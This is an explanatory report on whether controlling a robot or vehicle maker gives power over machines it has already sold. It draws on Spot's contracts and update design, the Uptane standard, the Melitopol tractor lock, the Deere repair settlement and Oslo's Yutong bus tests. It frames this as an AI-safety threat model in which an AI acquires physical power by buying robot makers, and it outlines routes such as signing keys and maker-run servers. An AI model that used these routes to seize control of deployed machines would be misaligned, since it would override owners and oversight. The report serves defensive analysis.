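# Owning a robot maker and commanding the robots it has already sold

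## What a maker keeps after selling a machine

Companies that build robots, vehicles and farm machinery often stay connected to their products after selling them. They send out new software, run online services that the machines use, and in some cases can send the machines commands remotely. If someone gains control of such a company, do they also gain control of the robots it has already sold? The answer matters for an argument in AI safety that an AI system running a company could acquire physical power by buying robot makers. The same question arises when an investor, a rival or a foreign state takes control.

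### Maker, owner and operator

Spot is a four-legged robot that the American company Boston Dynamics sells mainly for industrial inspection. Suppose a chemical plant buys one and pays a contractor to run it from day to day. Boston Dynamics is the maker, because it builds the robot and writes its software. The plant is the owner, because it holds legal title, and the contractor is the operator. If someone takes over Boston Dynamics, the plant still owns the robot and the contractor still runs it, so any control they gain over it has to come through something the maker kept.

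Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), in the version of 11 December 2025, the customer gets title to the robot on delivery, but the maker keeps title to the software. The customer gets a limited, non-transferable licence to use the software for the term written in the sales order. On that wording, someone who bought the plant's Spot second-hand would own the legs and motors but might still need the maker's permission to run them. The customer also promises not to reverse-engineer the product, which rules out the most direct way of finding out what the software does.

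Boston Dynamics also leases Spot. Under its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), the robot remains the company's "sole and exclusive property" and the customer has only a right to use it. Anyone who bought Boston Dynamics would therefore acquire its leased robots as ordinary assets. A maker's deployed fleet is all of its machines in use outside its premises. The robots in that fleet that it has sold outright are a harder case, because the maker has control over them only through its contracts and its connections to the machines.

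### The three connections

The connection with the widest reach is the over-the-air (OTA) update, new software that the maker sends to a machine by radio or internet, without a workshop visit. Much of it is firmware, the software stored in a machine that runs its hardware. Makers have a good reason to want this channel, since connected devices have security holes that need fixing. But *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things*, a 2021 document in the internet standards series by Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, points out that the mechanism that repairs faults can also change settings and add new functions. A channel that could carry only repairs would be hard to build, because a repair is also new software.

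Spot got this connection late. In 2024 the customer's administrator still loaded each new release onto the robot, and Boston Dynamics presented the lack of an over-the-air service as a security advantage. A year later, according to The Robot Report's *Orbit 5.0 adds features to Boston Dynamics’ Spot quadruped robot* (2025), Spot could receive over-the-air updates, starting with version 5.0 of Orbit, the company's fleet software. Humanoid robots are moving in the same direction. *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), lists over-the-air channels among the features these machines typically depend on.

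Cloud services are the second connection. Customers use Orbit software to schedule Spot's missions, edit its maps and review its photographs. They can run Orbit in a cloud managed by the maker, on an on-site server, or on their own virtual machine. Wherever Orbit runs, the maker hosts some functions. Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update* describes AI models for visual inspection that Boston Dynamics hosts and can change regularly without updating the customer's Orbit software. A machine has a cloud dependence if it needs the maker's servers to do some or all of its work. Machines also send the maker telemetry, which is data about their state, location or surroundings. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, the robot automatically sends performance data to the company whenever it is online, unless the customer switches this off.

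The third connection is direct remote command. Orbit lets the customer operate the robot remotely, and the customer creates the accounts and decides who may drive. Boston Dynamics also has its own remote access. Its white paper on the robot and its on-site server, *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), describes a service login through SSH, a standard method of working on a computer from elsewhere. Staff use it only for support, with advance notice and the customer's consent. Their credentials work for one specific robot and soon expire, and a log records who received them. The customer can also block the login at its own network without affecting the robot's work. This is the strongest of the protections, because notice, consent and logging are company policies that someone who took control of the company could rewrite.

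### How an update reaches a machine

An over-the-air (OTA) update passes through eight steps, and different people can stop it at different steps. Spot is the example where its maker has published the details. The example for vehicles is Uptane, an open standard with a detailed deployment guide. *zk-ScalHard* (2026), a paper on vehicle updates, describes Uptane as the industry's current standard.

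The maker's engineers first build the new version by writing code and combining it with software from suppliers. The suppliers' contribution can be large. The Uptane guide cites a car executive who admitted in 2020 that his company had developed only 10% of its vehicles' software in-house. Boston Dynamics packs everything for Spot into a single release file. Managers and engineers can stop an update at this stage, and so can a supplier that fails to deliver its part, at least until the maker finds another.

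The maker then signs the file, using a secret number called the signing key to compute a mark from the file's contents. Each machine holds a matching public number, which it can use to check the mark but not to produce one. If anyone changes the file afterwards, the mark no longer matches. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) explains that carmakers usually arrange their keys in layers, with a root key authorising the intermediate keys that sign the software. It adds that the security of the entire fleet depends on strict control of these keys, because anyone who obtains them can distribute malicious software with a valid signature.

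The keyholders can stop an update at this step, and a maker can have several of them. For the role that certifies the maker's own software files, Uptane gives the example of requiring signatures from three of four keys. If four people hold one key each, any two can block a release by refusing to sign. This is good protection against a thief or one corrupt employee. It is much weaker against the person who controls the company, who can replace the keyholders over time because they work for the company. Resignations and leaks might give a warning, but the signatures would still be valid.

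Before the general release, the maker tries the update on a small group of machines, and the Uptane guide recommends reserving test vehicles for this. Test staff can stop the update if something goes wrong. But the trial is only recommended, and vehicles don't check whether it took place, so a controller in a hurry could skip it.

The machine then downloads the file. In Uptane, a vehicle first reports which software it has, and a server under the maker's control selects what it should install next. The maker can therefore update one car, one model or all its vehicles on the road. The owner or whoever runs the network can stop the download by cutting the connection.

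The machine then automatically checks the signature, the version number and the type of hardware the file is meant for, with no person involved. This blocks forgeries, damaged files and obsolete versions. It does not block the maker, because a signature proves only where software came from, not what it does. An update from a company under new management passes as before.

Spot and the typical car differ in who controls the installation of updates. Boston Dynamics said in 2024 that the customer's administrator always chooses when to install a release, so an owner who distrusted one could decline to install it. Under Uptane's default arrangement, only the maker controls which updates go onto which vehicles, with no input from the driver, the mechanic or the fleet manager. The Uptane guide offers alternatives for rental companies and armed forces. In one, most of the vehicle's computers accept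 software only if both the maker's repository and a server run by the fleet manager have signed for it, so the fleet manager can veto updates to those computers. The maker decides whether an ordinary owner can have anything similar, and can use secure hardware to prevent it.

The new software takes effect when the machine restarts, and Medam and Bruce describe another signature check at that point. An operator can delay the restart for hours or days by keeping the machine running.

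If the update fails, the machine returns to the old version. Spot backs up its settings before it restarts, and after an interruption it restores the last release that worked. This protects against a power cut halfway through, but it doesn't help an owner who dislikes what a successful update has done, because only a failed update triggers the return. Going back by choice is even harder under Uptane, where the vehicle rejects any software with a lower release counter than the one it already has. This rule is meant to stop attackers from reinstalling versions with known security holes, but it also lets the maker decide whether a vehicle can go back.

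An owner can therefore object at three points: the download, the installation and the restart. On a car with the default arrangement, the owner can only cut the connection, and may not do so in time.

### Four grades of control

"Control of the fleet" can mean any of four grades of control. Each requires more than the one before, although the lowest two differ partly in when the effort is made.

Disabling a machine means making it stop or refuse to start by remote command. This requires a live link and one instruction that the machine will obey. The sender need not know where the robot is or what it is doing. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale say it "may disable some or all Product functionality" if a customer uses Spot to harm or intimidate people or animals, as a weapon, for illegal or ultra-hazardous purposes, or for unstructured use in the home, or if an academic buyer uses it for non-academic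 work. The terms don't specify a technical method. Their limits on when the company may disable a robot are contractual, so they restrain only a company that cares about being sued. This grade of control is familiar from news stories, such as the reported disabling of John Deere farm machines looted from the Ukrainian city of Melitopol.

Withholding means ending a service, licence or update that a machine needs. A maker can do this only if it arranged beforehand for the machine to need something and has kept supplying it. In a 2020 Associated Press story carried by NDTV, for example, a Boston Dynamics executive said the company could refuse to renew the Spot licence of a customer who broke the conditions, and that the robot would eventually deactivate. Boston Dynamics later announced that a Spot with a network connection could fetch its annual licence automatically. The company can also withhold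 Orbit, because the June 2025 version of its *Orbit Terms and Conditions of Subscription* (2024) lets either side end the 12-month subscription with 30 days' notice before renewal.

Once customers depend on the maker, withholding what they need is easy, because the maker only has to stop sending it. But this takes effect slowly, and a customer with months of warning can look for a substitute. Someone who took control of the maker and wanted every Spot in the world to stop on the same day could not rely on annual licences, unless they all happened to expire together.

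Altering means changing a machine's behavior by changing its software. It requires the signing key, engineers who understand the robot well enough to modify it without breaking it, and a route through all eight steps above. For the plant's Spot, that route has included an administrator who agrees to install the release. Unlike disabling or withholding, altering lets a controller change what the machine does while keeping it working.

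*Designed In*, an essay on connected robots from The Body Problem, gives reasons to doubt that a robot's owner would notice if the maker changed how the robot behaves. It imagines a logistics company with three hundred robots in a dozen warehouses that receives a routine update from a reputable maker. The update contains a retrained version of the model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The robots now grasp objects 4% more reliably in laboratory tests, but they also drive 12% more slowly in certain aisles. The operator cannot compare the old behaviour with the new and would probably never find out. The example is invented, but it is true that nobody can read a learned model line by line as an engineer reads ordinary code. This also makes sabotage harder for a malicious controller, because a maker that cannot list everything retraining has changed cannot be sure that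 a hidden change will appear in the intended place and nowhere else.

Directing means making a machine carry out chosen actions while someone else has it. People usually have this in mind when they imagine a company turning its robots against their owners, and it requires the most. To walk the plant's Spot to a particular valve, the controller needs a way to send commands that the robot will accept, a connection that stays up, camera images or a map, and a person or program to attend to each robot. It also works only if nobody on site switches the machine off. According to Boston Dynamics, everyone who operates a Spot must have an account that the customer provides and controls, so the maker has no standing right to drive it.

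Judging from the design, there appear to be two ways around that, though the company is not known to have used either. Orbit can operate a robot remotely, and a customer who uses the cloud version has connected the robot to a server that the maker administers. Someone with full control of that server could plausibly send the same commands as the customer. The maker could also alter the robot's own software, which determines whose commands it obeys, by signing a release that makes the robot obey someone else as well. Holding the signing key is not the same as commanding the fleet, but it removes the largest obstacle for machines that install whatever the maker sends.

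### Offline, and independent of the cloud

The obvious defence is offline operation, the use of a machine with no connection to its maker, which blocks both remote commands and over-the-air updates. Boston Dynamics states that its Spot robot and the robot's on-site server can both work in a fully isolated environment inside the customer's network. But a Spot can also carry an add-on unit with a cellular connection, which would keep the robot online even if the plant closed its Wi-Fi.

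Even when disconnection works, the robot no longer receives security fixes unless somebody brings them by hand. *Offline Updates Overview*, from the robot-arm maker Standard Bots, describes how this is done. The customer asks for the file, the company sends it, and the customer copies it to a USB stick and waits about 25 minutes for the arm to install it. The owner gains considerable control by deciding whether and when to update, but the file still comes from the maker, who can decline to send it or can put something unwelcome in it. Disconnecting also doesn't remove software that the maker has already installed.

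Disconnecting is no defence for a machine that depends on the cloud. If the plant runs Orbit in the cloud and cuts the line, it loses its mission schedules and inspection records, just as it would if the maker ended the subscription. The plant is protected if the functions it needs run on the robot or on its own premises, which is something to settle when buying. The Body Problem places products on a range from robots whose intelligence runs on the maker's servers to those of Matic, a California company whose home robots do all their perception, navigation and decision-making on board. Spot falls in between. With an on-site server, it can walk its rounds while disconnected, but it can't use the inspection models that Boston Dynamics hosts.

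A robot that is offline and has every program it needs on board can still stop working on a set date because its licence has expired. Spot customers can choose to have licences renew automatically, according to the release notes reproduced in Sphere Drones' *Boston Dynamics Spot Software Release Version 3.1*. But if the licence on an isolated robot expires, the maker has to issue a new one, however it is delivered. Disconnecting a robot stops the maker from disabling or directing it, but the maker can still withhold a renewal, so the robot's owner has to check what expires.

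*Designed In* proposes that an owner should be able to verify what software a robot runs, confirm that nobody has changed it remotely without consent, and use the robot without the network. Spot does well on the last point, but it offers less verification than its elaborate security might suggest. Its signature checks reliably show the plant that the robot runs what Boston Dynamics released, but the release file is encrypted and the contract forbids taking it apart. This arrangement gives an owner strong protection from hackers, but protection from the maker rests on the administrator's right to say no, with little information on which to base a refusal.

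### What to ask of a real incident

Designs and contracts establish what a maker could do. Incidents are better evidence of what makers, and people who got hold of their channels, have managed in practice, provided one asks the same four questions of each. The first is which grade of control the incident showed, because a report that a company "can take over" its machines often rests on a demonstration of disabling them, or only on the existence of an update channel. The second is who exercised the control. An outsider's use of a leaked key shows how strong the channel is, but not what the company would choose to do with it. The third is how many machines were affected. Stopping one stolen tractor and stopping a national fleet may use the same command, but they meet very different resistance. The fourth is what stopped it, if anything did. It may have been a person at the maker who refused,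 an owner who disconnected the machine, a court, or only the fact that nobody tried to go further.

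## The John Deere machines looted from Melitopol

On 1 May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had emptied a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine, and then found that the stolen machines would not run. John Deere is the brand of the American company Deere & Company, the world's largest maker of farm machinery. Commentators soon took the story as proof that a maker can stop its machines anywhere. The evidence for that is weaker than the story's fame suggests, and the machines came from a dealer's stock rather than from farmers' fields.

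### One unnamed contact

The original report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* by Fylyppov and Lister, describes a theft that went on for weeks. The looters first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder from the Agrotek dealership. Later they took everything else, 27 machines in all, worth nearly $5 million. Some went to a nearby village, and others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, a Russian region in the Caucasus, where GPS last placed them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. CNN's contact said that the looters there could not turn the harvesters on because they had been locked remotely. The contact had also heard, or guessed, that the looters had found consultants in Russia to get around the lock.

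Almost all of this comes from that one contact, a Ukrainian businessman whom CNN did not name for his safety. Someone in Melitopol could have watched the trucks leave, but the contact could hardly have seen what happened when a soldier tried to start a machine in Chechnya. He must have relied on tracking data or on someone else's word, and CNN did not say which.

The reports also leave unclear how many machines the lock stopped. CNN reported in its opening lines that the thieves could not use any of the equipment, but the contact's quoted words cover only the harvesters. The farm journalist Reichenberger (2022) wrote in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* only that someone had disabled "some of the equipment". On this evidence, the number could be anything from two to 27.

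The German broadcaster DW found that the dealer, Agrotek-Invest, had posted several times on Facebook about the theft, which included machinery from the Swedish firm Väderstad as well as Deere harvesters. Väderstad commented under the posts that the machines had been locked remotely. This is the only manufacturer's statement in the coverage, and it makes the remote lock more credible, although Väderstad may have meant only its own machines.

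*Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* (2022), in the British magazine Farmers Weekly, describes a video of tractors and combines on lorries with a police escort. The video is weaker evidence of the Melitopol looting because its Ukrainian caption places the theft in the Donetsk region, and Melitopol is in the neighbouring region of Zaporizhzhia. Overall, the looting at Agrotek is well supported, and some of the machines were probably locked, but the extent of the locking is unknown.

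### Dealer or maker?

CNN did not report who sent the command to lock the machines, and other outlets credited different parties. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, credited the dealership while citing only CNN, and The Washington Times (2022) did the same. Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* credited the maker in its headline. Cory Doctorow's essay for Pluralistic, *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors* (2022), credits John Deere in its subtitle and the dealership in its first paragraph. None of these articles contains new reporting on who sent the command, so the number crediting each party is not evidence for either account.

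The Drive (2022), a motoring site, noted that nobody had named the sender. It asked Deere but had received no answer by the time it published. Reichenberger also asked the major manufacturers about the stolen equipment, and none replied in time. Deere did publish a statement on the war, expressing concern for its staff and announcing that it had suspended shipments, but none of the reports on the theft quotes the company about the lock.

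The dealer seems more likely to have sent the command. Agrotek had lost the machines, knew exactly which ones they were, and by several accounts was tracking them by GPS. John Deere says on its page about Connected Support, its remote service programme, that a dealer can reprogram a customer's machine and push updates to it through JDLink, the company's data connection. Dealers therefore routinely work through the maker's channel, although reprogramming a machine is not the same as locking it.

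It matters whether Agrotek or Deere sent the lock command. If Agrotek sent it, an owner used an anti-theft function, supplied by Deere, on its own goods. If Deere sent it, the maker acted on machines that belonged to someone else, though presumably with the owner's approval. In either case, the maker did not act against the owner.

### How a remote lock works

Farm machines can have an immobiliser that works without a connection. According to *John Deere's digital security* in the South African magazine Farmer's Weekly, any John Deere tractor key will fit the door and ignition of the models sold in Britain and Ireland, but only the proper key will start the engine. This immobiliser doesn't stop thieves who have taken the keys along with the tractor.

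A remote lock adds a telematics unit, a small computer with a GPS receiver and a mobile-phone modem, wired to the machine's internal network. Typically, the owner or dealer logs in to a website and sends a command to the machine. The maker's server passes it to the unit, which instructs the engine's controller not to start the engine. On machines from Bobcat, another American maker, an engine that is off won't start after the command, according to Construction Equipment Guide. A running engine drops to reduced power, which is safer than cutting out on a slope or a road. The device is sold as protection against theft, but Bobcat's dealers can also use the command on rental customers who break their agreement, for example by falling behind with the rent.

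A machine must be online to receive the lock command. The stolen machines evidently were, since GPS positions were still coming in from Zakhan Yurt. Deere's Ukrainian-language telematics contract, John Deere (2018), may help explain this, because it treats Ukraine and Russia as parts of one service territory, so a machine taken across the border was still in the area the service covered. If the looters had disconnected the telematics units in Melitopol, they might have prevented both the tracking and the lock.

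Whether a lock holds after the machine loses its connection depends on where the machine stores the locked state. If the engine controller keeps it in its own memory, a disconnected machine stays locked and cannot receive the command to unlock. If the telematics unit holds the engine off, a mechanic might free the machine by removing the unit, unless the controller cannot run without it. A maker could also design a machine to need regular permission from a server, in which case losing the connection would lock it. None of the reports on Melitopol describes which design was involved. The search for consultants suggests that pulling out an antenna was not enough, but this is weak evidence from a second-hand account.

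The security magazine CSO, in *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022), attributed the lock to VIN-locking, a practice from the car industry in which only authorised technicians have the codes to work on a machine's internal network. VIN-locking may explain why the lock is hard to remove, since a thief who replaces a locked controller still needs software to make the machine accept the new one, but it does not explain how a command reaches a harvester in Chechnya. CSO also reported that American farmers had been buying cracked Deere software from Ukraine, including diagnostic programs, so the looters' consultants may have had access to similar tools. The Drive could not establish whether they ever succeeded in removing the lock.

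### What a dealer's stock can prove

Even if the lock worked exactly as described, it only made the machines unusable. The dealer knew which village they were in but could not recover them, because the village was under Russian control. The looters could still sell them for parts, which the contact expected to bring in some money. Nobody remotely commanded the harvesters to drive back or do anything else. This was therefore disabling, the lowest of the four grades of control, and its effect was limited because the looters had the machines.

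The stolen machines were a dealer's stock, which most retellings omit. The dealer presumably had their serial numbers and could have them locked without asking a farmer's permission. No farmer was relying on them for a harvest or had reason to sue, and everyone outside the Russian side wanted the lock to work. Someone who wanted to stop tractors on thousands of working farms would face objections from customers, dealers, lawyers and quite possibly employees. The Melitopol case doesn't show how effective that resistance would be.

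Doctorow nevertheless drew a general warning from the Melitopol case. He argued in Pluralistic that if Deere's technicians can disable any tractor anywhere, then so can anyone who hacks, bribes or blackmails a technician. That conclusion follows from the premise, but a dealer's ability to lock its own stock does not show that Deere's technicians can lock a stranger's tractor in another country.

John Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University, was less worried. He told CSO that attackers would have to break into one of the big manufacturers and then go from farm to farm, which is an inefficient way to damage a country's agriculture. Someone who already controls the manufacturer doesn't face the first obstacle. Whether they face the second depends on how the maker has built its servers. Under the Uptane standard for cars, a maker's server can choose software for one vehicle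 or for all of them. If Deere's systems are similar, having to go from farm to farm would slow down a rogue technician much more than it would slow down the company's own management.

### What Deere can do to machines it has sold

A long dispute over repairs provides better evidence about sold machines. A modern tractor has many electronic controllers, and a mechanic who replaces one may need special software to make the machine accept it. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* (2026) that Deere gave the full version of this software, Service ADVISOR, only to authorised dealers, while farmers and independent mechanics could get a weaker version that could not reprogram controllers.

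*A new jailbreak for John Deere tractors rides the right-to-repair wave* describes farmers around the world turning to tractor hacking to get past makers' digital locks. A hacker known as Sick Codes developed the jailbreak, which removes the maker's software limits, and presented it in August 2022 at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas. It gave full control of the touchscreen computer in the cab but required physical access to the hardware, so it did not show that an outsider could take over tractors remotely.

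In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and several states sued Deere, accusing it of monopolising repairs. One of Deere's defences was that its dealers did the repairs, so it could not be monopolising them. Judge Iain Johnston rejected that argument in June 2025 because Deere alone decides who may use the software, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The same reasoning applies to remote control, since a maker can leave the daily work to independent dealers and still have power over the machines if it controls the dealers' tools.

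The dispute also shows that a customer's machine can stop without anyone sending it a command. Deere's engines are programmed to shut down or lose power when their emissions system has a fault, a state that farmers call limp mode. The software to restart them was among the tools that the FTC accused Deere of withholding from owners. Without it, a farmer has to wait for a dealer to restart the machine, which can be costly in the middle of a harvest.

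Deere settled on 8 July 2026 without admitting or denying the accusations. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois would require Deere for ten years to offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair resources that dealers get, on "fair and reasonable terms". These include wireless software updates and the means to disable or reset an electronic lock or immobiliser when a repair requires it. Deere would also have to let owners and independent mechanics reprogram machines in an offline mode by 31 December 2026.

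This would end the need to call a dealer for many repairs, and it could help an owner whose machine had locked itself by mistake. But the farmer would still depend on Deere, installing the company's software with the company's tool after it had checked the farmer's credentials. John Deere's *Supporting Our Customers' Right to Safely Repair Their Equipment* states that the company does not support customers who modify the embedded software, for reasons that include safety, emissions and data security. The order does not forbid Deere to lock a machine or change its software remotely. It also covers only equipment in the United States, so it would not have helped a farmer in Ukraine.

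The order binds Deere's successors, so a buyer would inherit the duty to share repair tools. The buyer would also inherit Deere's remote connections, which the order does not limit. Deere must notify the FTC and the states at least 30 days before any merger or acquisition.

The order gains the force of law only when the judge signs it, but Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. The FTC (2026) reports the settlement on its case page and lists the case as pending. A parallel class action by farmers is further from being resolved. The class has more than 200,000 members, and the fairness hearing is set for 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Both sides have agreed to interpret the repair terms in the class action the same way as those in the FTC settlement.

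Deere technicians can remotely update machines the company has sold. They can also take control of the display in the cab to adjust a machine's settings, which John Deere says requires the customer's consent and an active data connection. This comes closer to directing a machine than anything reported from Melitopol, but adjusting settings for an operator in the cab is much more limited than driving the harvester against the operator's wishes.

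### Kadyrov's Cybertruck

In September 2024, two years after the Melitopol reports, the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov said that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had remotely disabled his Cybertruck, an electric pickup made by Tesla. According to Bloomberg's *Chechen Leader Kadyrov Says Musk Remotely Disabled Cybertruck* (2024), Kadyrov said the truck had carried a machine gun and done well in the war against Ukraine until then. He had claimed that Musk donated the truck, which Musk denied. Tesla's press service had not commented.

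Only Kadyrov's word supports the claim that the truck was disabled remotely. Musk had already contradicted his account of where it came from, and Kadyrov may have preferred a story of sabotage by a famous American to one of a breakdown. A truck in a war zone can stop for many reasons, and it is hard to tell a remote command from a failed component just by looking. Tesla's records could settle the question. The Melitopol story is better supported, because the dealer wrote publicly about the theft and a manufacturer confirmed that there had been a lock.

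If true, though, Kadyrov's claim would be more informative about makers than the Melitopol case. As far as is known, nobody had reported the truck stolen, and no owner had asked for help. The company's chief would have disabled it against the will of the man who had it, because of how he was using it. That is much closer to what people fear from someone who controls a maker, but an unsupported accusation is poor evidence that it has happened.

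## Yutong buses in Oslo and the maker's update channel

In the summer of 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding Akershus region, took a new Yutong electric bus into a disused mine to find out what the Chinese maker could still do to it. Ruter has more than 100 Yutong buses in its fleet. The test is better evidence about sold machines than the stories from Melitopol and Chechnya, because specialists examined a type of vehicle already in service. But they examined what Yutong could do, and Ruter reported no case of Yutong actually stopping a bus.

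### Two buses inside a mountain

The mine is at Franzefoss in Sandvika, west of Oslo, according to the trade publication Bus-News. Ruter also names Sandvika, though Nordisk Bil, retelling a story from the newspaper Aftenposten, puts the test in Drammen. The rock blocks mobile signals, so nobody outside could interfere with the buses during the tests. Two outside specialists helped: Tor Indstøy, who works on risk and threat intelligence at the telecoms group Telenor, and Arild Tjomsland, an adviser at the University of South-Eastern Norway. Ruter named the project Lion Cage.

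Ruter tested the new Yutong bus alongside a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. It wanted to know whether anyone could spy through the onboard cameras, and whether a maker could affect a bus through its internet connection.

Unlike the Yutong bus, the VDL bus had no over-the-air updates, so the testers had little reason to worry about it. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes Yutong's direct digital access to each bus for software updates and diagnostics. This access includes the control system for the battery and power supply, and it runs over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card. The card matters more for giving the bus its own internet connection than for being Romanian.

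This comparison cannot show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, because the two buses differed in age as well as origin. Over-the-air updates are fairly new in buses, and Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports that Mercedes has introduced them on its new eIntouro. A new European bus might have had much the same result as the Yutong.

Ruter's account of the cameras has changed since the test. In October 2025, Ruter reported that they had no internet connection, so there was no risk of the buses transmitting pictures. But Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026, version of 3 June) says that the cameras send images over the internet. The camera system was added to the buses later, and the images go only to the operators. The change shows that a first inspection can miss or misdescribe a bus's connections, though it has no bearing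 on whether Yutong can stop a bus.

The experts also found security holes in a Chinese platform for distributing software updates, whose clients include Yutong. They told the platform's provider, which has since dealt with the holes. Ruter did not explain what an attacker could have done with them. Still, the discovery suggests that a maker may share its update channel with a supplier, and that an outsider who broke into the supplier's systems might reach several makers' vehicles without taking over any of the makers.

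### What the test showed

Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus or make it inoperable. It described a route from the maker to the system that controls the bus's power, but did not report that anyone had stopped a bus by sending a command along it. *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, overstated this when it opened by reporting that the test had shown the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely.

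If Yutong disabled a bus, it would probably do so through a software update. heise's *Investigation* explains that an update could theoretically do this because the SIM card gives access to the bus's energy and battery management. The testers had therefore found a channel for altering the bus, which people feared Yutong would use to disable it. That is harder than sending a ready-made stop command like the one for farm machines, because someone at Yutong would have to write the harmful update, sign it and send it out.

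The buses have human drivers. Nobody found a way to drive them remotely, and Ruter said it can't be done. Movia, the public transport company for the Copenhagen area, told the Associated Press that the Norwegian advisers had presented the results at a conference and shown that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This is consistent with Ruter's warning, because driving a bus remotely requires control of its steering, brakes and motor, while stopping it may require only control of its power.

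Ruter's wording also leaves open whether a bus could lose power on the road or would only fail to start in the morning. Losing power on the road would endanger passengers, while a failure to start would leave them stranded. That could still be serious for a city, because Ruter's region has over a million journeys a day and Ruter expects public transport to help people get home or out of the city in a crisis.

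*Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, argues that the mere threat of sabotage, such as stopping buses, may be enough to coerce a country. This seems plausible, but the threat works only while the target cannot easily disconnect its buses, and Ruter found that it could easily disconnect its own.

### Cutting the line, or slowing it down

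The simplest defence is to take out the SIM card. The Yutong has only one connection through which outsiders can reach its critical functions, so removing the card isolates the bus at once. routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025) quotes Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, as saying that an operator can unplug the card without affecting the bus's performance on the road. If so, the Yutong does not depend on the cloud for basic operation.

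Without the card, though, the maker can't diagnose faults remotely, and someone has to install each update in person. Removing the cards also takes time in a fleet of more than 100, because staff have to visit every bus. If the first sign of trouble is that the buses won't start, it is too late to disconnect them.

Ruter therefore wanted a defence that would work while the buses stayed online. It began developing a firewall, a filter that lets only permitted data through, which Ruter rather than Yutong would control. It also arranged to delay signals to the buses so that its staff could look at an update before it arrived. By June 2026 the monitoring and delay were in place, but Ruter still described the firewall as under development.

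Staff can presumably see that an update is on its way and ask Yutong what it is for. But if the file is encrypted, like the releases for Spot, or consists of machine code without the source code, they may not be able to tell what it will do.

The delay is useful even when nobody can read the file. Ruter could install the update on one bus and drive it for a few days before releasing the file to the rest. That would be a good defence against a maker that wanted to stop the whole fleet at once, since the fault would show on the first bus before the others had the update. It would do much less against software that behaved normally for months and then shut the bus down on a set date, because the first bus would show no fault during the trial.

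### Why the next generation will be harder to isolate

Ruter's defences depend on today's buses being simple. Its experts compare the buses' functions to those of a car from 2016. The Yutong's internal systems have few links with one another, and only one path leads from the outside world to the critical ones, so a barrier on that path blocks all outside access to them. Ruter's chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, expects the next generation to have more integrated systems, which will make firewalls harder to build in.

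Suppose, for example, that a future bus has driver assistance that brakes for pedestrians, using cameras, maps and a model that the maker improves every month. The computer that controls the brakes would have to exchange data with computers that are online, so a firewall could no longer block all traffic to the critical systems. It would have to pass the useful messages and stop the harmful ones, and the operator would need the maker's help to tell them apart. Removing the SIM card might also disable a safety function.

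Integration would also let a hostile update do more. In a bus that can steer or brake by itself, the update could control those functions as well as cut the power. Ruter's experts therefore expect the risk to grow as buses become more autonomous. They believe Norway still has time to set requirements before such buses arrive. Ruter is putting stricter security terms into its new tenders, and it also planned to test more vehicles in 2026.

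### Yutong's reply

Sustainable Bus reports that Yutong rejected the allegations and told the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung that remote control was "technically impossible". Yutong said that the telematics unit has no physical link to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that over-the-air updates require the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, the interface and diagnostics.

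Yutong's point about steering and brakes is credible, since Ruter and its advisers agree that nobody can drive the bus remotely. But it doesn't address Ruter's main finding, which concerned the battery and power supply. A motor stops without electricity, even if nobody can send it a command. Yutong's list of unconnected systems includes propulsion but not the battery, so Yutong's and Ruter's accounts of the wiring could both be true.

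Yutong's and Ruter's statements conflict over what updates can change. If updates reach only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, Yutong should not be able to disable the bus with one. Part of the disagreement may come from what "access" means. To diagnose a battery, a maker has to read its temperature and charge, and reading alone would not let it switch the battery off. But Ruter reported access for software updates as well as diagnostics, and concluded that the maker could stop the bus. It has published a summary rather than the technical evidence, so outsiders cannot determine which statement is right. Ruter's finding deserves more weight on this point because its specialists examined the bus and named a specific way the maker could stop it. A demonstration on a parked bus would be better evidence than either statement.

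Operator approval would be a real safeguard if the bus itself enforced it. Ruter described the Yutong as capable of "autonomous" updates, which suggests that it can install them without anyone on site, though the operator might still have agreed beforehand. If approval is only Yutong's policy, new management could drop it. Even if the operator has to press a button on a screen, Yutong writes the software behind it and could remove that step. Yutong's reply mostly describes how the company behaves now, but a bus owner worried about a change of control needs to know which safeguards would remain if that behavior changed.

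### Denmark checks the paperwork

Movia began its own review in November 2025. It had 469 Chinese-made buses, 262 of them from Yutong, and it knew of no case in which anyone had deactivated one. Økonomiforvaltningen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a note from Copenhagen's finance administration, describes Movia reviewing its own risk assessments and those of its bus operators, including the possibility of remote deactivation.

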